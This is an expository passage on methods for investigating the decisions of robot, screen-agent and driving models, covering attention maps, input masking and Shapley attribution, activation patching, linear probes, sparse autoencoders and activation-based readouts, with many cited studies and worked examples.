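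Much of the visible focus appears at that later token, when the horizontal coordinate is already in the text, so a map from this token may reflect a choice the model has already partly made. The researchers had supplied the correct horizontal coordinate, but the focus remained, at 8.6 percent, when the model used its own.

The share of attention near the target didn't predict accuracy either. A version of the model that was also given the action type put 11.1 percent of its attention near the target, slightly less than the basic model, but hit the target on 35.8 percent of screens, compared with the basic model's 25.8 percent. However, giving that version the wrong action type reduced both its accuracy and its attention near the target. These results come from 120 screens and one training run per model, so they are weak evidence about larger agents.

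In *Where Not to Learn* (2026), rewarding a screen agent for correct clicks improved its clicking but made its attribution maps less likely to peak on the target.

### High attention without influence

In a single layer, a patch can receive a lot of attention and have little influence. If the action score is a weighted sum of the information that the action token receives, with weights w, patch j contributes aⱼ(w·vⱼ). A plain attention map shows only the attention weight aⱼ. In the earlier example, the bare table received most of the attention in layer 2 but contributed the least, because the information it passed on barely affected the score.

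For this simple layer, the gradient with respect to aⱼ is exactly w·vⱼ, so attention × gradient gives the patch's true contribution. With many layers, the product only approximates it. Even the true contribution alone isn't enough for an investigator to determine what would happen without the patch, because removing it would also change the remaining attention weights.

Some tokens, called attention sinks, collect attention for a reason unrelated to the task. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information. *SAGE* (2026) found that early and final layers of a vision-language model attended to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers depended on the question. A map that averages all the layers could therefore have the same bright spots for "delete the folder" and "open the folder".

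However, a token that looks like a sink may still matter. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reported that the first and last action tokens in a chunk receive a lot of attention, and called them sinks. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) then intervened on these tokens in π0.5 and found that the information they pass on has an effect. *VLA Knows Its Limits* also found that all the actions in a chunk attend to nearly the same image and word tokens, so an attention map is unlikely to explain why a robot's tenth movement went wrong when its third, in the same chunk, was fine.

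In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested the influence of attention heads by blocking selected heads' access to the image. They measured how far the model's probability for the correct answer fell, after subtracting the fall on an unrelated image. The result was −0.002, or no effect, for the 100 heads with the most image attention. It was as high as 0.126 for 100 heads chosen by how strongly the question's words attended to the relevant region. Changing which tokens' attention they measured replaced about half of the 100 heads selected.

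Kadir and Sonntag also questioned a common way of showing that attention matters, forcing it onto a region to see whether the answer changes. *Gaze Heads* (2026) had identified heads that follow whatever the model is describing and used them to redirect its answers. Kadir and Sonntag found that random heads from the same layers could redirect answers just as well at the usual strength.

Driving studies differ on how well attention reflects what influences a planner. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compared attention with each object's effect on a planner's driving in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and concluded that the relationship was correlational, not causal. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), the area along the car's route made up 2.2 percent of the planner's grid but received 12.9 percent of the attention, and interventions confirmed that the planner's predictions depended on a small set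 of locations along the route. That analysis used only 12 scenes, chosen to cover different commands and levels of difficulty, so it shows that attention can match influence in one planner but not how often it does.

Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, made the driving model Alpamayo-R1 attend more to selected road users. Its planned path moved by 2.0 cm when they did this in the first eight layers and by 67.6 cm when they did it in all 36. An early-layer attention map, which worked well for the robot arm on LIBERO, could therefore miss most of the attention that affects this model's planned path.

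### The argument over attention as explanation

Researchers had much the same debate about text models before VLAs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient measures of a word's importance. They could also often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, so they argued that neither set could be presented as the reason for it.

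Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a real model has to produce its weights by one learned procedure. They trained complete models to produce misleading weights and found that those weights guided a simpler model less well than the originals did. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. That is reasonable for understanding a model in general, but an accident investigator usually needs to know which of several possible causes was the actual one.

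Researchers also disagree about gradient maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers. The maps should have changed completely, since this erased what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from a method called guided backpropagation still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that some of these results could come from the tasks chosen for the test. Binder and colleagues (2023) argued that randomising a network from the top layer down preserves much of the signal from the lower layers, so the test does not reliably rank methods.

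Later theory has mostly supported the critics of plain attention. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) mathematically derived the explanations that attention weights and methods applied after training, such as gradients, give for a simple attention model. The explanations were quite different, and those from the methods applied after training captured more of what the model was doing. VLAs are far more complicated, but since the two approaches disagree even in a simple model, there is little reason to expect them to agree in a large one.

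### Uses for a map

A map is most useful for deciding what to test first. A screenshot may contain hundreds of elements, and rerunning the agent without each one would be slow. GRAF-VLA's results suggest that a good map can rank the important patches near the top. But an investigator should still test anything the incident makes suspicious, such as the grey warning, even if it is dark on the map.

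Maps can also help engineers find episodes worth examining. *DTP* (2026) found that attention on irrelevant regions was higher in failed robot episodes than in successful ones for all three models tested. A sudden rise in this attention could flag an episode for review, though it wouldn't establish why the robot failed.

A strange map can expose a problem in the model during development. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics team displayed the attention from action tokens at every step to understand failures. The team added extra tokens to absorb surplus attention, and in the example from the later model, attention follows the bag of popcorn that the robot is reaching for. The later model's maps are easier to read, but the maps alone don't show that the robot depends more on the bag.

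Anyone who puts a map in an audit file should record how they made it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) is a good example. For every attention figure, it lists whose attention the figure measures, which layers, heads and steps are averaged, and how the result is scaled. Without those details, another investigator can't tell whether a different map of the same incident reflects a change in the model's behaviour or only a different setting.

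## Changing the input to see whether the action changes

A heat map can suggest that a robot acted on a cup or that a screen agent took account of a warning. An investigator can test the suggestion, and so establish authority, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the logged input and save the action.
2. Hide or alter one region of the image.
3. Run the model again with the same random numbers, and measure how far the new action is from the saved one.
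4. Repeat with other regions and combinations of regions, then average the changes for each region.

### Averaging over random masks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, apply this procedure to robots. Their software lays a 7×7 grid over each camera image and generates 100 random masks, each of which keeps some cells sharp and blurs the rest. The model plans a motion from every masked image. The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of region i is

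ISSᵢ = [1 / N(1 − p)] Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖âₖ − a*‖²

N is the number of masks, and p is the probability that a mask keeps a region. mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k keeps region i and 0 if mask k hides it, so only masks that hide region i are counted. a* is the motion planned from the full image, and âₖ is the motion planned from masked image k.

The score is an unbiased estimate of the average change in the motion when region i is hidden and the masks hide other regions at random. The proof requires independent masks with a known p, and the model must always output the same motion for the same masked image. π0.5, the model in the study, does this only if the investigator fixes its random numbers.

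An irrelevant region can have a high score. Suppose an image contains only a cup and a wall, the masks hide each half the time, and hiding the cup always changes the motion by 8 units. The cup scores 8, but the wall scores 4, because half of the masks that hide the wall also hide the cup. Subtracting the average change over all masks, 4, gives the wall its correct score of 0. Zhang and colleagues use the ranking of regions, which the subtraction doesn't affect, but an auditor shouldn't present the wall's raw score as evidence that the wall mattered.

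The paper is also inconsistent about p, which it first defines as the probability of keeping a region and later calls the masking ratio. The chosen value of 0.3 could therefore mean that either 30 or 70 percent of the image stays sharp. If only 30 percent does, the test would mostly measure how the robot behaves when it can barely see.

Squared distance is a reasonable measure of change if the model has one preferred motion. If its possible motions follow a bell curve of fixed width σ, the squared distance between two average motions is 2σ² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But if a robot can pass a box on either side, two runs could differ greatly because one went left and the other right, even if the mask had no influence.

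### Reliance on the background

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much of the influence comes from parts of the scene that shouldn't matter, such as wall colours and reflections. They call this the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR):

NMR@k = average of |Hₖ ∩ B| / |Hₖ|

Hₖ is the set of highest-scoring regions that together account for k percent of the total score, and B is the irrelevant background. If Hₖ contains 20 regions and 5 of them are on the wall, which is part of B, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25.

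In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 59 percent of trials on 18 tasks from its training and 24 percent of trials on 23 new tasks. Success was lower on tasks where the model relied more on the background. The correlation between success and NMR@10, a measure of that reliance, was −0.77.

The correlation is strong, but it probably overstates how well the ratio predicts generalisation. The researchers tried five values of k and highlighted the one with the strongest result. They also pooled familiar and new tasks, so the correlation may partly reflect unfamiliar tasks being harder in general. A high ratio is a good reason to test a robot against a different background, but it doesn't show that the background caused a particular failure.

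To compare ISS with attention maps, the researchers altered the background in 1,000 episodes and checked whether each map changed more when the robot's motion changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This test favours ISS because ISS is calculated from changes in motion. The attention maps also came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction, so maps of the action tokens' attention might have done better.

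### Following a change to the end of the task

A test on one frame measures only the next planned motion. A robot may misread one image and correct itself at the next, or it may grip a cup slightly badly and drop it ten seconds later.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) therefore change the input during a simulated task and let the robot continue to the end. They tested the model OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks. It has four inputs: images from a camera overlooking the scene, images from a camera on the wrist, readings of the robot's own body, and the instruction. Kim and Park divide a successful run into phases, usually four or five, wherever the motion changes markedly. One input during one phase is a "block".

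They replace some of the blocks with uninformative substitutes, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and restart the task from the same position. The cameras then record whatever follows from the robot's altered motion. Kim and Park measure whether the task succeeds and calculate each block's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors:

φ(b) = average over orderings of [V(blocks before b, plus b) − V(blocks before b)]

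V is the success rate when only the listed blocks keep their real input. A task with twenty blocks has 1,048,576 possible combinations, so Kim and Park sample 128 random orderings, which takes 2,688 simulated runs.

The most important input changed at least once between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera was prominent early and the body readings became more important later. An investigator who tested a single late frame might wrongly conclude that the robot hardly used its wrist camera.

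Following the run to its end also gave a better ranking of the blocks. Kim and Park removed the highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success, which was 0.81 for their own ranking, 0.67 for a ranking based on immediate changes in motion, and 0.28 for a random one. A simpler method, which replaces one block at a time and records whether the task succeeds, reached 0.78, so most of the improvement in this test probably came from using the outcome, and little from the Shapley calculation.

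The robot sometimes completed the task by moving its arm along a different path. Among pairs of blocks where later information could replace earlier information, the later block helped compensate for the loss of the earlier information in about 81 percent of cases. In about 63 percent, it did so without bringing the arm back towards its original path. A single-frame test would have detected the change in motion but not that the robot could still complete the task.

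The main limitation for accident investigators is that the phases come from a successful run, whereas an investigation usually starts with a failure. The method also replaces whole inputs, so it could show that the wrist camera mattered while the gripper was closing, but not whether the robot needed to see the cup's handle.

### Three elements in one screenshot

The same kind of test works on a stored screenshot. Suppose the "Delete" dialog contains a company logo, the folder's name ("2019 archive") and the grey warning that four people are editing files. An investigator erases each in turn and runs the agent 100 times on each version. The invented results are:

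| Erased | Clicks "Delete" | Clicks "Cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 |
| Company logo | 30 | 70 |
| Folder name | 8 | 92 |
| Grey warning | 98 | 2 |

The logo has no measurable effect. The folder's name makes deletion more likely, probably because "2019 archive" sounds old, and the warning makes it much less likely.

With 100 runs per version and rates near 30 percent, a difference of up to about 13 points in such a table could easily be chance. If the model outputs the probability of each possible action, the investigator can compare those probabilities directly and needs fewer runs.

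### When either of two elements is enough

Now suppose a red label reading "In use" replaces the logo:

| Erased | Clicks "Delete" | Clicks "Cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 |
| Grey warning | 31 | 69 |
| Red label | 30 | 70 |
| Warning and label | 98 | 2 |

When an agent sees two warnings and either one is enough to make it stop, erasing only one has almost no effect on its action. An investigator who tested the warnings only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores them, and might recommend unnecessary retraining.

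Kim and Park's measure of interaction can identify this problem. If V is the number of "Cancel" clicks, it is

V(both) − V(warning only) − V(label only) + V(neither) = 70 − 70 − 69 + 2 = −67

A large negative value means the elements are redundant, while a positive one means they have more effect together than separately. The Shapley calculation divides the credit almost equally, with 34.5 clicks for the warning and 33.5 for the label. Random masks also help, because some hide both elements at once.

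Another solution is to test whether an element is enough by itself. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, score a set of regions S on both sufficiency and necessity. For a single output token y, the score is

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + [1 − p(y | S hidden)]

The warning and the label would each do well on the first term even though neither does well on the second.

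Information erased from one screenshot may still appear in another. *Fine-MFA* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid the key screenshots from a model diagnosing failed computer tasks. They also hid identical copies and any screenshot within five steps that independently showed the same fact. An investigator who reruns an agent with part of its history erased needs to take the same precaution.

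The accessibility tree can also contain a copy of what the screenshot shows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, changed a value in a web page's structure but left the screenshot unchanged, then asked seven models what the screen displayed. Given only the screenshot, the models had answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly. When the altered structure was included, they switched to the false value on 30 to 75 percent of the questions they had got right. GPT-5.4 switched on 51 percent. On real pages whose structure had gone out of date, models followed the old value in up to 88 percent of cases.

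These were mostly questions about the screen, so the figures don't directly measure wrong clicks. Still, erasing a warning from the screenshot might have no effect because the agent can read it in the tree. The investigator should erase it from the screenshot and the tree separately, and then from both.

Opposing effects can also cancel out. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a small artificial example in which an agent retrieves a record and then calls a tool, and the outcome depends equally on both. The tool call usually follows the record but does the opposite one time in ten. On those runs, changing the record shifts the outcome one way directly and equally far the other way through the tool call, so the total effect is exactly zero. Repeating the test for these runs with the original random numbers gives zero every time, even though the record matters.

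### More realistic changes

Blurred and blank regions are unlike most of a model's training data, so the action may change because the image looks strange, not because an object is missing. Kim and Park checked this by repeating their analysis with average images, plain grey, blur and noise. Any two of these substitutes gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, but the sizes of the effects varied. An investigator should try more than one substitute and trust the ranking more than the exact scores.

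Replacing part of an image with something plausible is usually better than blanking it out. In driving research, investigators can remove an object photorealistically or use matched scenes with and without an obstacle. Web pages are even easier to change, because the investigator can edit the page and take a new screenshot.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used such edits in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows. For each product category, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored", and recorded which product the agent chose. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each of these features affected the choice.

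In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to choose a product from the top row as an identical one directly below it. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. After an update, Gemini's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so an investigator who tests a newer version could get the opposite result.

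These are average tendencies, and they can't explain why an agent bought one particular stapler. But they could suggest testing that purchase by swapping the two rows on the stored page and rerunning the agent.

*Where Not to Learn* masks parts of Android screenshots and scores how well the remaining parts support the agent's output. In one example, two versions of an agent clicked the same correct tick mark but, according to the scores, relied on different parts of the screen. The scores cover the agent's written reasoning as well as its click, so a region could score highly because it affected the wording.

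Tests of how an early screenshot affected a much later click still seem to be rare. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives a formula that an investigator could use. It removes one component c from the agent's history τ and measures how much less likely the recorded action becomes:

s(c) = (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, τ) − log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, τ without c)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the action. Removing a whole step can leave a history that no real run would produce, such as a dialog that opens without a click. Mahale avoids this by having the agent make that step's decision again instead of deleting the step. But if the agent always makes the same decision there, the measured effect is zero however important the step was.

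### Swapping values inside the network

Erasing the warning can show that it affected the click, but not where in the network the information had its effect. Activation patching can help to locate it. The investigator needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a dialog with the warning and the same dialog with a neutral sentence. The model runs on both, and the investigator saves its internal values from the run with the warning. The model then runs again on the neutral dialog, but with the saved values copied in at one layer and position ℓ. The effect is

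AcP(ℓ) = M(neutral run with copied values at ℓ) − M(neutral run)

M is a number that summarises the output, such as the probability of clicking "Delete". If the copied values lower this probability from 98 to 35 percent, they contain most of the information that kept the agent from clicking.

Each location needs another run. Testing 32 layers at 1,000 positions would take 32,000 runs. Attribution patching is a much cheaper approximation that estimates all of the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

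AP(ℓ) = (values with warning − values without) · gradient of M

The gradient comes from the run without the warning. The formula assumes that M changes linearly between the two sets of values, and the estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Suppose M stays at 0 until an internal value x exceeds 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit of x. If x goes from 0 to 3, the real effect is 2. But the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

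*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the two methods on two robot models. The study used recorded steps from simulated tasks and altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right", or deleting the text. For GR00T N1.7, the approximation closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

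Some of the approximation's worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In several layers, the approximation showed almost no effect where real patching showed a strong one. Leaving those instructions out raised the correlation only to 0.097. An investigator who uses the approximation should therefore check it against real patching on the same model. Wulff and Cangelosi changed only the instructions, so even the good result for GR00T N1.7 may not apply to changes in the camera images.

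### Cost and access

Calculating ISS for one image took Zhang and colleagues 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary run of the model. Their robot planned a motion 2.5 times a second, so analysing every planned motion in a 20-second episode would take more than four minutes. That is too slow to do while the robot is running, but fast enough for investigating an accident afterwards. The method of Chen and colleagues runs the model 1,275 times to rank 50 regions, and took between 3 and 13 minutes per image in their tests.

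Testing combinations of elements takes more model calls than testing elements one at a time. A screenshot with 20 elements has 190 pairs, so erasing each element and each pair in turn makes 210 versions. At 100 runs per version, that is 21,000 model calls for one click. The investigator can avoid most of these calls by testing only pairs whose elements could give the agent the same information.

Erasing parts of the input requires the least access. A customer of a hosted model can send edited screenshots and count the clicks if the company still offers the same version. Chen and colleagues' scores also require token probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. Both kinds of patching require access to the model's internal values. An outside investigator studying a car or a commercial robot may be unable to run the model without the manufacturer's help.

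Mahale gives a further reason to log the random numbers from the original run. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether a zero effect came from a step that did nothing or from effects that cancelled out. The EU AI Act's logging duty might eventually encourage companies to keep such records, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

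## Reading what the model's internal state encodes

If erasing a pedestrian from the image leaves a car's planned path unchanged, the pedestrian did not affect that plan. The network may not have encoded the pedestrian at all, or it may have encoded the pedestrian without using that information to plan the path. Investigators who have the model's weights can try to distinguish these cases by examining the network's internal activations, usually with a small classifier called a linear probe.

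### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose investigators want to know whether a driving model encodes an obstacle in its lane. They would:

1. Run the model on several hundred scenes and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each scene according to whether it contained an obstacle, using some source other than the model.
3. Fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for scenes with an obstacle and low for the rest.
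4. Test the probe on scenes from places it has never encountered.

For a list of activations h, the probe's estimate of the probability of an obstacle is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Because the probe only adds up weighted activations, it can do little computation of its own. If it succeeds, the information was probably already there in a fairly direct form.

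Researchers often evaluate probes by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random scene with an obstacle scores higher than a random scene without one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Step 4 matters because a probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate up to 4,097 scenes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The new scenes should also come from new places. If most of the obstacles were on one street, the probe could learn to recognise the street.

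A successful probe establishes availability but not authority. A network could encode the colour of every parked car without the colours affecting its driving.

### Checking what the probe has learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal state of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

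| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network could learn almost any labels, so its score of 97.3 percent is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

A control for a driving probe could give each site a random label, to test how easily the probe recognises sites. Another could shuffle the real labels among scenes at the same site. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes both kinds of control for probes on language models, with positions in a chain of reasoning instead of sites. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

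Investigators can also fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. If the probe works equally well there, it may be detecting information that passes through from the pixels, and its success is little evidence of what the model learned.

### A driving model that encodes obstacles and hits them

Cercola and colleagues studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA, using a probe and controlled changes to the input. The model writes out its reasoning and then refines random noise into a path covering the next 6.4 seconds.

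They ask whether a hazard is available in the model's visual representation, before the model combines it with the car's recent speed. They then ask whether the hazard has authority over the path, which they define as

Δₕ(e) = D(q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)))

Here o₁ and o₀ are the observations with and without the hazard, and e is the car's recent motion, which is the same in both cases. The path generator receives the combined representation z and generates a distribution of paths q, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. A third property, action-side sufficiency, is whether the generator can produce a safe path when given the necessary constraint directly.

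In practice, the researchers measured simpler quantities, such as how far forward the planned path went. They called authority insufficient if the hazard's effect was small compared with that of another input and the path still hit the obstacle. There is no fixed threshold, so this requires some judgement.

The main test used 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, and 24 matching scenes without one. A linear probe separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.998, yet 58.1 percent of the model's sampled paths entered the area of road the obstacle occupied. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0 percent. In most paths starting 8 metres away, the vehicle braked almost to a stop, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

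The matched scenes keep the probe from using the street as a clue. But they differ only in whether there is an object on the road, so the AUC doesn't show that the model encodes the object as something it must brake for. Readouts refitted in a second simulator separated vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. If the model doesn't clearly encode that the vehicle ahead has stopped, then some of the failure in that simulator could be one of availability.

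#### What the planned speed depended on

The researchers also removed one input at a time on 120 recorded drives. Removing the car's motion history changed its planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On 120 unusual drives, with roadworks or dense crowds, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras mattered relatively more for steering. Swapping in the reasoning from another drive had the smallest effect on planned distance.

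The tenfold ratio is less serious than it sounds, because even an excellent planner would make large errors without knowing the car's speed. In 6.4 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 32 metres more than one travelling at 10.

A comparison on real roads has a similar weakness. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and at 0.009 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. The matched scenes are better evidence because the obstacle in them did block the way.

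In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead. The share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, while the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This suggests that the written reasoning has little effect on speed, but the images changed too, so the test doesn't isolate the reasoning. Many of the planned paths at that distance already ended almost in a stop, leaving little room for more braking.

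#### When the model could react as it approached

A single plan might be harmless if the model corrected it as the car got closer. The researchers therefore placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in reconstructions of real drives and let the model replan repeatedly. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had driven cleanly without the added vehicle. At the relevant moments, the car could have stopped by braking gently at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

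A stricter test took a vehicle already in the recording and made it stop at a place it had driven through in the original. In 24 scenes, the model's car had to brake to avoid it. The stopped vehicle did influence the model, which slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the vehicle kept moving, but the effect was too small to prevent a collision in 13 of the 24 scenes.

#### Why the model could have braked

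To test action-side sufficiency, the researchers pushed each path towards a safe stop while the model was generating it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ)

xₖ is the unfinished path at step k, and v is the model's own refinement over a step of size Δt. E is a penalty that grows as the path goes past a safe stopping point. Subtracting its gradient pulls the path back, with a strength set by ηₖ.

Given the obstacle's exact position, this guidance cut intrusion from 58.1 to 14.5 percent and eliminated contact in the 24 scenes that required braking. The weights, images, reasoning, motion history and starting noise were unchanged, so the original failure wasn't caused by the generator being unable to produce a stop.

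Strong enough guidance could turn almost any path into a stop, even if the network contributed little. But the unguided model had already braked almost to a stop at close range, which supports the same conclusion. All the remaining intrusions at the original sites were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop even with guidance, so about a quarter of the original intrusions may have been unavoidable.

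The researchers then replaced the exact position with estimates from the model's own visual activations. At the new sites, intrusion was 28.6 percent when the readout used summary statistics for the whole image, 11.7 percent when it kept each activation's location in the image, and 6.0 percent with exact positions. The obstacle's distance was therefore largely available in the activations too, but a readout that discarded locations missed much of it.

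Even the better readout activated in only 81 percent of the obstacle scenes at new sites. The readout for hazard presence didn't work in the second simulator until the researchers refitted it. So if an investigator fits a probe on simulated scenes and applies it to a real crash, a negative result doesn't prove that the model missed the hazard.

#### How far the result extends

The full set of tests covers only one model, Alpamayo-1.5, and every hazard in them was simulated or inserted into a reconstruction. The researchers also ran smaller checks on two other driving models. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12 percent of cases whether or not there was a hazard. VaVAM, which plans from video without receiving the car's speed, had a lower intrusion rate but crashed just as often in closed-loop tests, and usually left the drivable road. These checks suggest that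 the problem isn't unique to Alpamayo-1.5, but they don't show that all three models fail for the same reason.

### Similar tests on robots and images

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in robots by changing which object the instruction named. In simulation, four models still headed for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. Two models running on real robots did so in 80.8 and 94.2 percent of trials. Yet linear probes recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from the models' activations.

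That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read the instruction's tokens, which contained the object's name. A probe on the tokens that generate the motion would show whether the name had reached the part of the network that determines where the agent moves.

A more direct approach is to train a probe to detect whether a model relied on its image at all. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried this with models that answer questions about images. They labelled an answer as not relying on the image if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed. To keep the probe from learning the topic instead, they paired differently worded versions of the same question about the same image, where only one version's answer received that label.

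On these pairs, ordinary linear probes on the models' main activations were 57 to 75 percent accurate, depending on the model and the set of questions. Probes that used the difference between paired activations were 71 to 97 percent accurate, but an investigator examining a single incident would first have to create a suitable pair. The labels are also uncertain, since a model might guess correctly without an image and still use the image when it has one.

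### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what an analyst has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into recurring parts, called features, without using labels. It approximates each list of activations x as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢαᵢ

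The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing, such as a gripper near a bowl.

An analyst still has to work out what each feature means. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues gave a feature a name from a fixed list only if the name was right at least 90 percent of the time on new episodes. On OpenVLA, neither an untrained copy of the model nor random directions produced a name that met this threshold.

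These feature names could help explain why a gripper closed short of a bowl. If the "about to close" feature is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the model probably closed the gripper too early rather than misjudging the bowl's position.

Holding features at a high value tested whether they affected motion. On OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92 percent of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. On π0.5, it moved the arm in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore correctly describe when the feature is active but be misleading about its effect.

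The features detected failures well in simulation, with an AUC of 0.991 on π0.5, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations. On two real-robot tasks, the AUCs were only 0.70 and 0.60, and neither was clearly better than chance. Diagnosing failures was harder still, and descriptions generated from the features identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the real robot, features for holding a lid sometimes became active when the robot had never grasped the lid.

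A sparse autoencoder can also lose information that the robot needs, even when its reconstruction score is high. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. For π0.5, they averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens, reconstructed that average, and put it back into the model. The reconstruction captured more than 95 percent of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent.

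### Turning activations into words

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built a readout from the attention heads that vision-language models use to read text in images. The readout turns the activations for an image patch into probabilities for words. A patch containing the printed word "PATHWAY" gives "pathway", and one containing clouds gives "cloud".

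The readout was almost perfect at detecting whether a given object was in a photograph, but poor at locating it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its overlap with the object's true outline was 0.19 for one model and 0.25 for another. In the "Delete" example, an investigator could look for words such as "editing" anywhere in the image, without expecting them to appear exactly over the grey warning.

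If no sensible word appears, the readout method may have failed. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that an older method could interpret fewer than 20 percent of the image tokens in models based on Qwen2, while the paper's new method consistently interpreted more.

An activation oracle is a model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the one under investigation, that answers questions about that model's activations. An investigator could ask it whether the screen contained a warning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the current problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so neither a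 "yes" nor a "no" is reliable by itself.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use one model to describe an activation h in a short text z and another to reconstruct h from z alone. Training reduces the error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction, so it doesn't require known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report that the reconstructions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations.

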